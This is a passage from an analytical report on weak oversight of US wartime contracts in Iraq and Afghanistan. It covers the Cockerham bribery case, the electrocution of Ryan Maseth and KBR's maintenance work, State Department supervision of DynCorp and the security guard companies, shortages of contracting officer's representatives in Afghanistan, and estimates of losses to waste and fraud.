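Gansler played down the scale of the fraud. In Gansler and Bruno's *U.S. Army Needs More People, Oversight, to Improve Contracting*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he compared the 78 cases with 400,000 contracts in 2006 and said it wasn't fair to call fraud widespread. But 400,000 is roughly the number of contract actions the Army took worldwide that year, while the joint command handled about 38,000 a year. One case could also cover many contracts, and the Army said in November 2007 that its investigations affected contracts worth more than $6 billion.

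The evidence supports a narrower claim than the commission's. Air Force contracting officers rarely appeared among the suspects, and training may be part of the reason. Air Force officers could start in contracting as second lieutenants, and their contracting squadrons trained and deployed together, while Army officers entered the field after eight years or more in other jobs. An Air Force captain was therefore more likely to work beside people who knew what an ordinary purchase looked like and might ask about an odd one. Training probably did not work by teaching people that bribery is wrong. Cockerham's lawyer said that his client received the courses he needed only after his assignment was over, but Cockerham already knew the rule, since he routed cash through his sister.

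### A dishonest officer in a thin office

More staff would not have made Cockerham honest, and more inspectors might not have caught him. Under the residual arrangement he earned money on every unit that arrived, so a COR who counted each pallet of water would have found nothing missing. The harm came from the choice of company, any overpayment, and possibly the size of the orders. A COR normally sees none of that and reports defects to the contracting officer, who in this case was taking the bribes.

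Catching Cockerham from inside the office would have taken a second person with access to the bids and orders and enough time to check them. The staff shortage did matter here, because 24 people committing $930 million a year could not easily spare three officers for each purchase. Splitting the work does not always prevent bribery, since Cockerham found other officers willing to join him, and a larger office might have offered him more recruits. But each officer he approached could have reported him, and an officer who handles all three steps alone does not have to take that risk.

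As part of its response, from October 2007 the Army moved the Kuwait office's contracts worth more than $1 million to a purchasing centre at Rock Island, Illinois. This made bribery harder to arrange because officials there would not meet the contractors every day. But it also put the contracting officer thousands of miles from the work, as at Abu Ghraib, so officials at Rock Island depended on DCMA and on CORs in Kuwait to find out whether the companies were doing their jobs.

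## Electrical work on US bases in Iraq and the death of Ryan Maseth

The Army also ran LOGCAP from Rock Island, where officials relied on DCMA and CORs in the same way to check KBR's work in Iraq. A soldier's death in January 2008 led Congress to ask whether any of these people could judge an electrician's work.

Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth, a 24-year-old Green Beret from Pittsburgh, lived in the Radwaniyah Palace Complex in Baghdad, a group of about 200 buildings that dated from Saddam Hussein's rule. On 2 January he was electrocuted when he stepped into the shower. The soldier who found him also received a severe shock. Army officials first told his mother, Cheryl Harris, that he had taken an electrical appliance into the shower. She kept asking, and in July the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2009) held a hearing at which DCMA, the Army, the Pentagon's inspector general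 and KBR had to answer questions under oath.

### How the water pipes became live

A pump on the roof supplied the shower. Electricians normally ground such a pump by running a wire from its metal casing to the earth. If a live part inside the pump then touches the casing, a large current flows through the wire and trips a breaker, which cuts the power almost at once. This pump was not properly grounded. When it overheated and failed, its casing and the water pipes became live and stayed live. The breaker also failed, apparently because of tar from recent roof repairs.

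An ungrounded pump moves water just as well as a grounded one, so an inspector who turned on the shower would have found nothing wrong. The missing ground matters only after a second fault occurs inside the pump, and finding it before then requires testing the connection to the earth.

### Four years of warnings

In October 2004 the Army's safety centre called electrocution a "killer of soldiers" and counted five deaths in Iraq that year. One soldier had died on a shower-room floor after current travelled from the water heater through the pipes. The centre told commanders to make contractors ground electrical systems properly. The first serviceman to die, Specialist Chase Whitham, was electrocuted in a recently renovated swimming pool in Mosul. UPI (2009) reported that an improperly grounded water pump killed him, as one later killed Maseth.

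In February 2007, DCMA's staff in Iraq also reported 283 fires in five months at facilities that KBR maintained, and called electrical faults the "primary safety threat, theater wide". The fires had killed at least two soldiers. In May 2008 a DCMA official was still warning superiors by email that nobody had taken corrective action or increased surveillance.

The warnings about Maseth's building were more specific. KBR inspected it in February 2007 and found serious electrical problems, including in the main circuit panel. Sergeant First Class Justin Hummer, who had the room before Maseth, said in a sworn statement that the shower shocked him four or five times between June and October 2007, and that he once used a wooden handle to turn it off. A work order for the building dated 8 July 2007 reads "pipes have voltage, get shocked in shower". According to Hummer, KBR workers came each time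 he asked for a repair, but the shocks continued.

Nobody had an overview of the deaths either. In July 2008 General Petraeus counted 13 Americans electrocuted in Iraq, KBR's chief executive counted 15 deaths, and the inspector general counted 16. Stars and Stripes' *Army continues criminal probes into Iraq electrocutions* (2009) put the figure at 19 Americans by October 2009. Representative Stephen Lynch, a former construction manager who had just visited Iraq, told the hearing that units had no database of such accidents, so a unit in Baghdad could easily have been unaware of a death in Mosul.

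### What KBR had to do

Under LOGCAP the Army chose a level of maintenance for each building. At Level A, KBR could inspect, maintain and repair a building without waiting for instructions. At Level B, it made only the repairs the Army asked for and did no routine inspections, preventive maintenance or upgrades. Maseth's building was Level B. The "mayor", the military officer who ran the complex, was mainly responsible for choosing the level, although the LOGCAP office and DCMA took part in the negotiations.

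Level B was presumably chosen for its price. Representative Tom Davis said that an initial estimate for bringing the complex up to LOGCAP standards was $10 million, compared with $3 million for Level B. Jeffrey Parsons, the head of the Army Contracting Command, had heard of the higher estimate but had seen no proof that it existed. He did not know why the mayor had accepted Level B for a building with known electrical faults, or whether commanders below the mayor understood the risk.

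KBR relied on this arrangement in its defence. Thomas Bruni, its engineering and construction manager in Iraq, testified that KBR had reported the faults in February 2007 and had sent the Army the same inspection again that November. The Army authorised no repairs either time. Bruni also denied that KBR had installed the pump. He thought Iraqi workers probably had, because it was sealed with camel-hair string, as was common locally, instead of Teflon tape.

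KBR had no authority to rewire a Level B building on its own initiative, which is a good answer to questions about the February inspection but a poor one to Hummer's complaints, because Level B covered repairs on request. The committee also had a work order from the morning after Hummer's July complaint, in which KBR recorded that three people spent three hours replacing a pressure switch and a water pump. Bruni said this pump was at another building, because a related document placed it on the eastern side and the pump at Maseth's building was on the roof. Bruni may be right, since Hummer requested repairs for more than one building, but in that case the committee had no record of what KBR did about the voltage in the pipes.

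Lynch pointed out that KBR had an option between repairing the system and leaving it alone. On an ordinary building site, anyone who finds a dangerous circuit can disconnect it and tag it until someone pays for the repair. Bruni replied that the military decided where soldiers lived. Yet in February 2008, after Maseth's death, KBR's managers went to DCMA's commander, and together they cut off power and water to some buildings in the complex.

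### Who could judge the electrical work

Parsons told the committee that neither the LOGCAP office nor DCMA had the expertise to oversee KBR's electrical work adequately. By then, the United States had been occupying buildings in Iraq for five years.

Keith Ernst, who had directed DCMA until that April, attributed this to the agency's peacetime work in factories, which had left it without a body of staff who knew about drinking water, waste treatment, dining halls or building maintenance. In Iraq, its quality assurance representatives checked whether KBR had the right quality-control processes and relied on CORs to inspect the work itself.

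At the end of April 2008 DCMA had more than 600 CORs, whom Ernst described as its technical experts. Its contracts supported 124 forward bases in Iraq, Afghanistan and neighbouring countries, so there were about five CORs per base for food, laundry, water, power and everything else. DCMA relied on combat units for technical knowledge that they mostly didn't have, since a unit that supplies CORs has little reason to include an electrician. When Representative Brian Bilbray asked who signed off KBR's electrical installations, Bruni said that a quality assurance representative did so if one was available. He could not say whether that person was a trained electrician.

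However, KBR's inspectors had found serious electrical faults in Maseth's building eleven months before he died. They rated the systems as serviceable on condition that the faults were repaired, and gave the results to the mayor. After his death, KBR inspected again and recommended evacuating six buildings as uninhabitable. DCMA's head in Iraq wrote that the overwhelming majority of the new findings were identical to the old ones. When asked, Bruni said that "essentially, nothing" had changed in the twelve months between the inspections.

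The government had no one of its own who could read the first inspection and object to the word "serviceable". An officer running 200 old buildings sees long lists of deficiencies, and a layman cannot tell from such a list which item can kill. A check of KBR's processes would not have revealed the danger either, because KBR had twice inspected the building, recorded the faults and sent the record to the right office.

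### Inspections and empty posts

After Maseth's death, the special operations command in Iraq sent electricians to check and repair every building under its control, and DCMA funded KBR to fix hazards at the palace complex. KBR's inspection there found that most of the electrical panels and 45 water pumps needed replacing. Petraeus then assigned Major General Tim McHale to handle electrical safety across Iraq. McHale had to set a common standard, because contractors had been following several codes, and find inspectors who could apply it. Navy and Air Force construction engineers came first, and the Army Corps of Engineers was to send more. By then KBR had also inspected the solid buildings that troops occupied, and the Army planned to have a third party check its results.

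The programme grew to cover about 90,000 US-maintained facilities, according to Fox News' *Inspector General Finds Army, Contractor at Fault in Soldier's Electrocution*, and was still under way in July 2009. Its size roughly indicates how much work had gone without a qualified check, but not how many buildings were dangerous.

On 21 July 2008, nine days before the hearing, the Army also modified the LOGCAP contract to set clearer qualifications for electricians. KBR had to produce a plan for recruiting, training and certifying tradespeople, including foreign workers and subcontractors' staff. Until then the government had left much of this to the company. Debbie Crawford, who had nearly 30 years in the trade, supervised local Iraqi electricians for KBR in Baghdad from 2004. In *Contractor Misconduct and the Electrocution Deaths of American Soldiers in Iraq* (2008), she complained to Senate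 Democrats about a lack of proper tools and material.

DCMA had more trouble finding its own specialists. In May 2009, sixteen months after Maseth died, its director, Charlie Williams, told the Commission on Wartime Contracting, an inquiry set up by Congress, that the agency was short of 57 technical specialists, 36 of them in Iraq. It also lacked 335 CORs in Iraq and another 335 in Afghanistan. *Defense Logistical Support Contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan* (Grasso 2010) quotes these figures, which add up to 727 empty posts.

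### Who was to blame

Two days before the hearing, the inspector general's office reported in its first findings that it had no credible evidence that KBR or DCMA had known of life-threatening hazards in the building. Waxman, the committee's chairman, then showed the acting inspector general, Gordon Heddell, the work order about voltage in the pipes. Heddell, who had not seen it until the committee's staff produced it, agreed that it was credible evidence that KBR had known.

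The Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) issued two reports dated 24 July 2009, one on Maseth's death and one on seventeen other incidents. According to Stars and Stripes, he found that the maintenance contractor and military commanders had both failed to ensure the troops' safety, and that minimum safety requirements could have prevented some of the deaths. Fox News quoted his finding that "multiple systems and organizations" had exposed Maseth to unacceptable risk.

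DCMA's share of the responsibility is harder to separate from the Army's. It could direct KBR to do only the work the Army had decided to pay for, and Williams said the Army's commands set the priorities. But DCMA's staff had named electrical faults as the main safety threat in Iraq almost a year before Maseth died, and the agency could have asked for electricians then. The commanders' failure was simpler. Representative Darrell Issa, a former Army officer, said that when a sergeant reported the shocks, his superiors should have closed the shower immediately, regardless of the contract. None of the former servicemen on the panel disagreed.

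Army criminal investigators spent eleven months on the case. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Completes Staff Sgt. Maseth Death Investigation* (2009), they found insufficient evidence that any person or entity was criminally culpable and agreed with the medical examiner that the death was accidental. A civil case was already in the courts when the House committee met. The inspector general had also urged the Army to reopen several of the death investigations, but UPI reported that lost evidence hampered the work.

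Better supervision of KBR would have prevented few of the other deaths. Parsons could connect only Maseth's death to a building maintained under LOGCAP, and eight of the first 16 deaths came from contact with power lines. Linking a death to KBR also depends on knowing who maintained the equipment involved. Staff Sergeant Christopher Everett died in 2005 while using an ungrounded power washer in a motor pool. A DCMA letter had put a motor pool generator at his camp on KBR's maintenance list, but Bruni said it was 100 or 200 metres from where Everett died and did not supply power there.

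### Checklists and borrowed electricians

Maseth might have lived if a checklist had required staff to cut the power and close the room whenever anyone reported a shock. A COR, a sergeant or a kitchen worker could follow that rule without knowing why pipes become live. It would have applied to Hummer's complaint, six months before Maseth died. The room would also have to stay closed. In May 2004 a soldier died after he put a locked and disconnected shower back into service.

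That rule works only when there is a symptom. A list will catch an ungrounded pump that has not yet shocked anyone only if it includes a test of the pump's connection to the earth and gives the reading that counts as a pass. A soldier with a meter could probably learn to do this test in an afternoon, but someone who knows electrical work has to write it and choose the standard. The Americans in Iraq had no common standard until 2008. The soldier would also miss any fault the list left out, such as tar in a breaker.

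A borrowed electrician can deal with unexpected problems and judge which faults to fix first. Bilbray thought finding someone qualified should have been easy, because any American town of 10,000 people can have a building inspector check a new electrical system, and the Pentagon could have hired retired inspectors on short contracts. Parsons knew of nothing to prevent it. The Army already had the expertise, since a safety specialist at its Corps of Engineers was quoted in the 2004 warning, but the LOGCAP office and DCMA had no one who knew enough to recognize that they needed such a person.

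Borrowed specialists also leave, and the next roof repair can make their survey out of date. Their findings go to an officer who has to find the money to act on them, as KBR's did in 2007. Ernst preferred a remedy from the Gansler Commission, which had recommended making DCMA responsible for base services in the United States, with extra staff, so that its people would learn the work in peacetime. Otherwise, he said, the organisations that already oversaw such services at home should do the same in the war zone.

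## State Department contracts for police trainers and guards in Iraq

DCMA had hundreds of CORs in the region and still could not judge KBR's electrical work. The State Department had only one COR in Iraq until early 2007, although its contract there with DynCorp was the largest in the department's history, as the Center for Public Integrity reported. DynCorp supplied American police officers to advise and train the Iraqi police.

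State's law-enforcement bureau awarded DynCorp the contract in February 2004. DynCorp also built camps, built and ran a police training centre in Jordan, and housed, fed and guarded the advisers. By December 2009 the department had committed $2.5 billion to the contract and spent $2.1 billion. The Pentagon managed the training programme, set its requirements and transferred money to State, which managed the contract and paid the bills. The officers best placed to see whether the Iraqi police were improving therefore did not check DynCorp's bills.

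### The audit that had to stop

Congress had created a Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) to audit this kind of spending. In March 2007, SIGIR announced an audit of what the DynCorp contract required, what the company had provided, how the money was spent and who had checked. State officials soon told the auditors that they lacked the information to say what DynCorp had provided or where the money had gone, and the auditors suspended their work. SIGIR's *Interim Review of DynCorp International, LLC, Spending Under Its Contract* (2007) reports that DynCorp had trained police and delivered equipment, but that State did not know specifically what it had received for most of the $1.2 billion it had paid.

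The lone COR had approved invoices without questioning them. Checking them properly would have taken a lot of work, since an invoice could have thousands of lines and mix fixed labour rates, expenses that needed receipts, and costs to which DynCorp added a fee. State's finance records were not a reliable substitute, because staff had often entered payments under the wrong category or found the invoices too unclear to classify. When State began its own review, it told the auditors about a $1.8 million X-ray scanner that nobody had used and $387,000 in hotel bills for DynCorp officials who could have stayed in existing quarters. Just before the auditors published their report, State said that both examples came from Afghanistan.

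State decided to recheck every invoice from before October 2006, which it expected to take 11 people three to five years. It had also amended the contract to let it review bills after paying them and reclaim money. By September 2007 these efforts in Iraq had produced $0.7 million in refunds and $1.1 million in rejected charges. State counted a much larger saving, $113.7 million, from negotiating down DynCorp's price proposals. Some of that saving may not be real, because a company can start with a high proposal, but refusing a price before the work starts is easier than recovering money years later.

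A dispute over a camp in Baghdad shows how hard it can be to recover money from a contractor. KPBS (2007) reported that State paid $43.8 million for a residential camp that stood empty for months, including about $4.2 million for 20 VIP trailers and an Olympic-size pool. The Iraqi interior ministry had ordered these extras without US authorisation. In June 2007 State demanded about $4.1 million back. DynCorp replied that the previous contracting officer and COR had approved the work. Only the contracting officer had the authority to approve it, so State's claim depended on what the officials had done in 2004 and on the state of their files. The Justice Department then told State to suspend collection because of a related case, and the money was still in dispute in January 2010. State salvaged part of the camp by moving 495 of its trailers to the embassy.

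### What three CORs could check

SIGIR's *Long-standing Weaknesses in Department of State's Oversight of DynCorp Contract* (2010) re-examined the contract after State had promised improvements. In 2007, State said it was increasing its contract staff in Iraq from one to seven and that five had already arrived. The audit found that State had never had more than four contracting officer's representatives (CORs) there at once, and had three in November 2009. State's 2007 figures may include staff who were not CORs.

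Of the three, only one checked invoices under the current order, to which State had committed almost $800 million. He was supposed to reject an invoice if any answer on his 18-question checklist was no. On some checklists he had answered yes to the question about labour rates without comparing any rate with the contract. He did so because he regarded his review as preliminary and believed that colleagues in Washington verified the rates. But the one person in Washington who processed current invoices said he relied on the COR.

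The COR checked the payroll by comparing the names on an invoice with a staff roster. DynCorp's headquarters had produced both lists, so a match did not prove that either was correct. The auditors took the roster to the camps and found that some of the advisers on it had moved elsewhere. Each camp's own roster was accurate, and DynCorp could account for everyone on it. When the auditors compared timecards with leave records, they found that some people had been overpaid and others underpaid. DynCorp then began checking all its timecards and found errors in 30 percent of those from the first few locations.

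Anyone who read the bills should have noticed some of the waste. DynCorp leased two generators for a camp in Erbil for more than three years at a total cost of $450,000, although the landlord had offered to sell them for $78,000 and State already owned generators it could have used. The lease came up for renewal every six months. In Baghdad, State rented a plot of land at almost seven times the price per square foot the embassy paid for a nearby plot, then gave it up after four months.

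More CORs would not necessarily have stopped this, because CORs had made some of the decisions. One of them helped negotiate the price of the Baghdad plot and also wrote the government's "independent" cost estimate. That estimate was $150,000 a month, with no explanation, and it made the agreed rent of $90,000 look low. At a COR's request, DynCorp also sent a 16-person security team to guard six prison advisers who already had guards from another company, in an area that DynCorp's staff considered very safe. A typical team of 13 cost about $4.5 million a year. SIGIR agreed that three CORs were too few, but did not accept State's plan for 11 because State had not worked out what each of them should do.

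The review of old invoices had also slowed. It had seven staff in August 2009, only two of them assigned to Iraq, and five by December. The reviewers found that supervisors had not signed 93 percent of some 3,000 timesheets from one early order, and that at least half lacked the employee's signature. State planned to reclaim unsupported labour charges. However, an unsigned timesheet doesn't prove that the person was idle, and after several years there may be no way to find out. The auditors also found no written reason why State had given DynCorp the largest order, worth $1.4 billion, without letting two other companies compete.

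State accepted the recommendations but rejected the claim that poor oversight had left $2.5 billion vulnerable to waste and fraud. That figure is the contract's full value, and the auditors did not find that most of it had gone missing. A 2009 inventory of $145 million in government property held by DynCorp found only $68,500 missing. State was still poorly placed to give assurances about the invoices. SIGIR had reported in April 2008 that contract administration was improving, but in 2010 it found that State had not taken all the steps it had claimed.

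DynCorp's spokesman, Douglas Ebner, told the Center for Public Integrity that "the audit did not look at performance". He was largely right, as the auditors had examined State's supervision rather than how well the Iraqi police were learning. State could not have shown how well they were learning either, because its quality assurance manager had left Iraq in October 2008 and nobody had carried out a formal inspection since. State's three CORs mostly read the monthly reports of DynCorp's own four-person quality team.

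The State Department did better at choosing the advisers. Its officials read each candidate's résumé, attended the two-week selection course and had to approve everyone DynCorp sent. The buyer had made no comparable check on the interrogators CACI sent to Abu Ghraib. Recruitment took place in the United States, so State's officials could attend without security clearances, armoured cars or a year's posting to Baghdad.

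### The Kennedy panel and the convoys

State also hired armed guards to drive its diplomats around Iraq, under a separate contract with Blackwater, DynCorp and Triple Canopy. The Gansler Commission left security contracts out of its inquiry. After Blackwater guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square on 16 September 2007, the secretary of state set up a panel of outside experts, usually called the Kennedy panel after its member Patrick Kennedy. The panel reported in October that the security operation had kept American officials safe but needed better oversight and coordination.

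State had only 36 special agents in Iraq, according to GAO's *Rebuilding Iraq* (2008), and they had duties besides overseeing the contractors. The guard companies had 1,290 people there a year later, including support staff. The panel wanted an agent to ride with every convoy. It also asked State to put video and audio recorders in each vehicle, keep recordings of radio traffic and satellite tracking data, and send investigators to the scene whenever a guard fired a weapon.

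The State Department adopted most of these recommendations. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Status of the Secretary of State's Panel on Personal Protective Services* (2008) counted 81 agents in December 2008, 45 of them in new posts, and agents accompanied most convoys. By July the department had fitted cameras to 191 vehicles, and every protective mission included at least one of these vehicles. It refused to paint identifying numbers on vehicles, and the inspectors accepted that it could identify them without numbers, through tracking and recordings.

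The embassy recorded 89 uses of deadly force by its guards in 2007 and one in the first ten months of 2008. Its officials mainly credited better security in Baghdad. Cameras can't explain the initial fall, because State did not amend the contracts to provide for them until 11 February 2008, when the monthly count had already dropped to one or none. The agents may have helped, since State began giving them formal responsibility for supervising the contractors in December 2007. The stricter firearms rules of February may have helped too. The count may leave out some shootings, because the embassy's investigators looked into 13 firearm discharges in 2008, along with 35 uses of warning flares.

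A former embassy security officer had described the years before the shootings as the "Wild West", when guards sped down the wrong side of the road, threw water bottles and fired at civilians to keep them away. The inspectors concluded that convoys had become less aggressive, and officials partly credited the agents, cameras and new rules.

### The cost of an agent in every convoy

State could not hire agents quickly enough, so it moved them from other posts. GAO reported that the moves hurt the protection of visiting dignitaries and investigations into passport and visa fraud. State had to borrow officers from another federal agency to secure the Middle East peace summit at Annapolis. Congress paid for 100 new positions to fill the gaps. Even so, agents in Iraq worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and one agent on his first assignment served alone in Erbil for nine months.

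State's inspectors called cameras a "cost-effective substitution" for putting an agent in each convoy. Cameras can also help clear guards of false accusations. When Iraqi officials blamed embassy vehicles for traffic accidents, the embassy used the recordings to check whether those vehicles had been there. Installation was slow because cars arrived from the United States without the equipment and few technicians could do the work. Cameras also can't replace an agent's ability to tell a driver to slow down, and someone has to watch the recordings.

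As the Army prepared to leave, State faced a larger job with the same shortage. In April 2010 Kennedy, by then under secretary for management, wrote to the Pentagon that his department's security service had resources "inadequate to the extreme challenges in Iraq", according to the Commission on Wartime Contracting (2010).

### Reading the bills and riding in the car

The agents could recognize good protection work because protecting officials was their own profession. State therefore had the in-house expertise that DCMA lacked for electrical work. But the agents' contract training was a general 40-hour course. In the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Diplomatic Security's Management of Personal Protective Services in Iraq* (2009), they reported "excellent awareness" of how the guards did their jobs but "minimal insight" into whether the companies allocated costs properly.

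A State Department agent riding in a convoy may be able to stop a guard from shooting at a car that poses no threat, an incident no invoice would record. But the agent can't tell by riding along that a company has charged twice or used the wrong pay rate, and may not notice a service that nobody needs. At Tallil in 2007, between 30 and 53 security specialists went more than six months without a convoy. Requiring an agent in every convoy would not have exposed this. Someone in Washington could have found it in an afternoon by comparing staff costs with trips.

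Checking paperwork also scales better. One auditor can compare prices in several cities or follow a lease through six renewals, and can return to the file later if a question comes up. These checks work best when the records come from different sources, unlike the COR's two lists. The Pentagon's contract auditors compared the hours DynCorp had billed for 21 employees with the hours it had paid them, and questioned $162,869. But paperwork is of little use if nobody created it properly at the time, and it shows very little about the quality of a police lesson or the way a convoy treated other drivers.

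The two methods also fail at the same time when each supervisor assumes that someone else is checking. State's headquarters carefully checked the arithmetic on the guards' attendance sheets and compared the sheets with travel receipts. Nobody checked them in the field, although agents worked beside the people listed and could have compared a sheet with the team in a few minutes at the start of a trip. The sheets State had showed repeated shortages of medics, marksmen and interpreters, but State did not begin deducting money for these shortages until June 2008.

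The government also sometimes left on-site oversight to the contractors themselves. A hired manager and six Blackwater employees ran the embassy office that counted government equipment held by the guard companies, including Blackwater. After the inspectors objected, the State Department put one of its own agents in charge.

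## Contracting officer's representatives in Afghanistan, 2009–2012

State's agents in Iraq knew guard work, but most of the Pentagon's contracting officer's representatives (CORs) in Afghanistan were infantrymen or supply soldiers asked to check builders, caterers and private guards. Pentagon commitments on contracts there rose from $11 billion in fiscal year 2010 to more than $16 billion in 2011, when they covered over 24,600 contracts and orders.

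In June 2009 the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) had 253 of the 576 contracting officer's representatives it needed in Afghanistan and 985 of the 1,252 it needed in Iraq, according to *Warfighter Support* (Solis 2010), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee. Other contracts had no DCMA team. Officials at one contracting command in Afghanistan told GAO in December 2009 that awarding contracts took up all their time, so they could not oversee any.

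### What GAO's auditors did

Between April 2010 and March 2012, GAO examined whether the required training prepared CORs for the job, whether they knew enough about the work they were checking, and whether there were enough of them. Its auditors attended a week-long COR course at Fort Carson, Colorado, and completed the online courses of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers. They then interviewed more than 150 commanders, contracting staff and CORs in Afghanistan, from over 30 organisations and units at Bagram, Kabul, Kandahar and Camp Leatherneck.

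This design is better for learning how supervision failed than how often it failed. The auditors picked units available during their visit and did not review every contract. Many of the cases come from contracting officials, who had some reason to blame a COR instead of their own office. Pentagon staff supplied the photographs of bad buildings, and the auditors chose the ones that best illustrated the problems. Still, the Pentagon agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, and other inspectors had reported similar defects.

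### A dining hall without a kitchen

Contracting staff told the auditors that some of the CORs who drafted statements of work pasted in text from old ones without adapting it. One statement for a dining facility left out the kitchen, so the contractor built it without one, and the Pentagon had to write a second statement to add the kitchen. Another COR ordered floors and tents but forgot the equipment to connect them to a power supply, so the tents had no heating, cooling or light until the unit bought that equipment separately.

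An inspector could have visited the dining facility every day without finding a breach, so the three factors of oversight capacity help only if the contract describes what the buyer needs. GAO found that the required courses didn't explain in detail how to write such a description.

Gaps in training also left some CORs unsure of their powers and duties. One was telling a contractor to do construction work and fix defects without direction from the contracting officer, unaware that this might be unauthorised. Others did not realise they were supposed to report poor work. One Afghan company received $70,000 to build a latrine and shower unit but could not finish it properly, and it took a second contract, for about $130,000, to make the unit usable.

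GAO's second finding was that some CORs lacked the technical knowledge to oversee their contracts. At a forward base, the welds on the guard-tower stairs cracked, and the stairs were too unstable to climb. The COR had not known enough to spot the bad welding early, so the Army had to tear the stairs down and rebuild them. Another COR accepted block walls with large holes where the scaffolding had been. A soldier with no building experience might not know that such holes make a wall unstable.

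CORs on DCMA's contracts could ask its specialists for help, but there were few of them. DCMA was short 57 specialists in 2009, and only 19 of those had arrived by January 2010. When GAO visited in February 2011, CORs working for the main military contracting command in Afghanistan had no specialists to ask. A dining facility for 1,000 people stood unused for a year because of faults such as bad wiring and plumbing, and the repairs cost another $190,000.

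The third finding was that there were too few CORs. One told the auditors about overseeing more than a dozen construction projects under way at nearly the same time in different places. A COR has to be on site when the builders pour the footings or install the wiring and pipes, because much of this is hard to inspect later. This COR could not be at every site for those stages, and officials said the government sometimes discovered problems only after a building was complete.

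Officials also blamed an overloaded COR when a contractor built a $2.4 million compound of five buildings outside the base's security walls, where nobody could use it. The statement of work had placed it inside. The COR could have noticed the mistake by visiting the site in the first week, without any engineering knowledge. Of the cases in the audit, this one most clearly supports more inspection.

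### Why training did not close the gap

The Pentagon knew about the problem well before GAO's visit. The Gansler Commission had reported in 2007 that CORs usually had no experience managing contracts. *At What Cost?*, the Commission on Wartime Contracting's 2009 interim report to Congress, called the process for appointing and training CORs "broken". Soldiers in Iraq said they had arrived without knowing they might have to do the job, and one described the selection of CORs as a "Hey, you" pickup game. A COR in Afghanistan had received a two-hour course.

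By 2011 the Pentagon had added a course on war zones and a certification programme. But the courses mostly dealt with low-risk contracts and taught little about Afghan companies, which the military was hiring in large numbers as part of its strategy. Many of these firms were new to American standards, and their staff did not always know English. Some CORs told GAO they had expected the work to be much like dealing with an American supplier.

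A second stage of training was meant to cover the COR's specific contract, including its technical requirements and invoices. The contracting officer was supposed to provide this training but was often too busy awarding other contracts. DCMA did better because its full-time quality assurance staff taught its CORs and continued to advise them afterwards.

Even a well-trained COR had little time for oversight, because the military rated soldiers on their main jobs and checking contracts came second. Army officials told GAO that commanders, especially in combat units, did not see contract oversight as a task for fighting troops, and some thought another organisation should do it.

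CORs also left when their units went home. Pentagon policy required a COR before a contract was awarded but made no provision for replacing one who left. By 2009 contracting officials had begun tracking departure dates to find successors earlier, a change the Commission on Wartime Contracting welcomed, but GAO still found frequent gaps between CORs two years later. Even a successor who arrived on time had to learn from scratch which contractors cut corners.

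Distance made oversight harder. Contracting officer's representatives (CORs) at remote sites sometimes had no electronic link to their contracting officers, so they had to guess when they had questions. One military officer told the Commission about contracts in Afghanistan whose CORs were in the United States. The Defense Contract Management Agency had tried letting contractors police themselves, and told the commissioners that this "did not work out".

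A course could not have closed all of the gap. A soldier can learn in a week what a COR may sign, but learning to judge a weld takes much longer. The Army would have had to choose CORs who already knew the trade or send someone else with that knowledge, as it eventually did with electricians in Iraq.

### How many contracts one COR can oversee

In April 2009, the average COR in the region had 3.55 contracts, according to the Commission on Wartime Contracting. One in Afghanistan had 19. Another had 15 contracts and four performance reviews to handle after finishing three primary duties. If that COR could spare ten hours a week for the contracts, each would get 40 minutes, including travel and paperwork. The ten hours is a hypothetical figure and probably a generous one.

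The contracting command required a unit's commander to state that a nominee for contracting officer's representative (COR) would have enough time for the job, but nobody had defined how much time was enough. GAO therefore recommended that the Pentagon set standards for how many contracts one COR could manage, based on how technical and complex the contracts were.

Such a standard is hard to write because contracts differ so much. The Commission thought that a short, cheap contract for a single service might need no COR, while a large and technically difficult one might need a COR full-time. A soldier could probably oversee ten contracts for portable toilets more easily than one for a hospital. The workload in construction also varies, so a COR might manage four sites in a quiet month but be unable to oversee two that are pouring concrete on the same morning. One unit in Afghanistan gave each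 of its dining facilities its own COR, but this was still too few, because the facilities ran around the clock and one person could not always be on duty.

A strict limit would also have required more CORs than units were supplying. CORs averaged 3.55 contracts each, so a limit of two would have required at least three-quarters more CORs, when DCMA had fewer than half the number it needed in Afghanistan. Until October 2009, DCMA's policy was to appoint a COR for every service. It then began assigning CORs according to risk instead, which presumably left some low-risk services without one.

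The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation and promised to publish standards. Its March 2015 instruction on CORs lets the contracting officer decide how many contracts a COR can handle, based on their size, scope and complexity, instead of setting a number. The officer must make sure the COR has enough time for each contract. GAO accepted this and marked the recommendation as implemented.

The instruction improves on the old procedure by requiring the contracting officer to consider a COR's other contracts, which a commander might not know about. But "sufficient time" remains undefined, and a contracting officer who needs a COR before a contract can go ahead has a reason to be optimistic about how much time a candidate has. A rule stated in hours might work better. The contracting officer could estimate how many hours of inspection a contract needs each month, and the commander could agree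 in writing to release the COR for that long.

### Where the $31 billion to $60 billion came from

*Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), the final report of the Commission on Wartime Contracting, gives the best-known estimate of the government's losses to waste and fraud in Iraq and Afghanistan, between $31 billion and $60 billion.

The Commission on Wartime Contracting estimated that waste and fraud accounted for $30.9 billion to $59.7 billion of the $206 billion total for contracts and grants from fiscal year 2002, projected to the end of 2011. It put waste at 10 to 20 percent of the total ($20.6 billion to $41.2 billion) and fraud at 5 to 9 percent ($10.3 billion to $18.5 billion). Dov Zakheim, a commissioner who had been the Pentagon's comptroller when both wars began, told PBS that waste meant money "that you needn't have spent".

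The percentages are the commissioners' judgement. They acknowledged that no commonly accepted method exists for measuring waste, and drew on 25 hearings, 15 trips to the war zones, hundreds of interviews and hundreds of audits. Auditors usually go where they expect trouble, so a rate based on their reports may be too high for contracts in general. But the Commission called its estimate conservative, and left out projects that would later become waste because the Iraqi or Afghan government could not afford to run them.

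The commissioners noted that their range for fraud was consistent with a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that businesses lose 7 percent of revenue to fraud. This makes the range plausible, but the 7 percent figure isn't specific to Afghanistan. Prosecutions can't confirm the range either. By June 2011, a task force of criminal investigators had opened 876 cases and closed 332 of them, and prosecutors had charged 150 people and companies.

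### How much of the loss came from weak oversight

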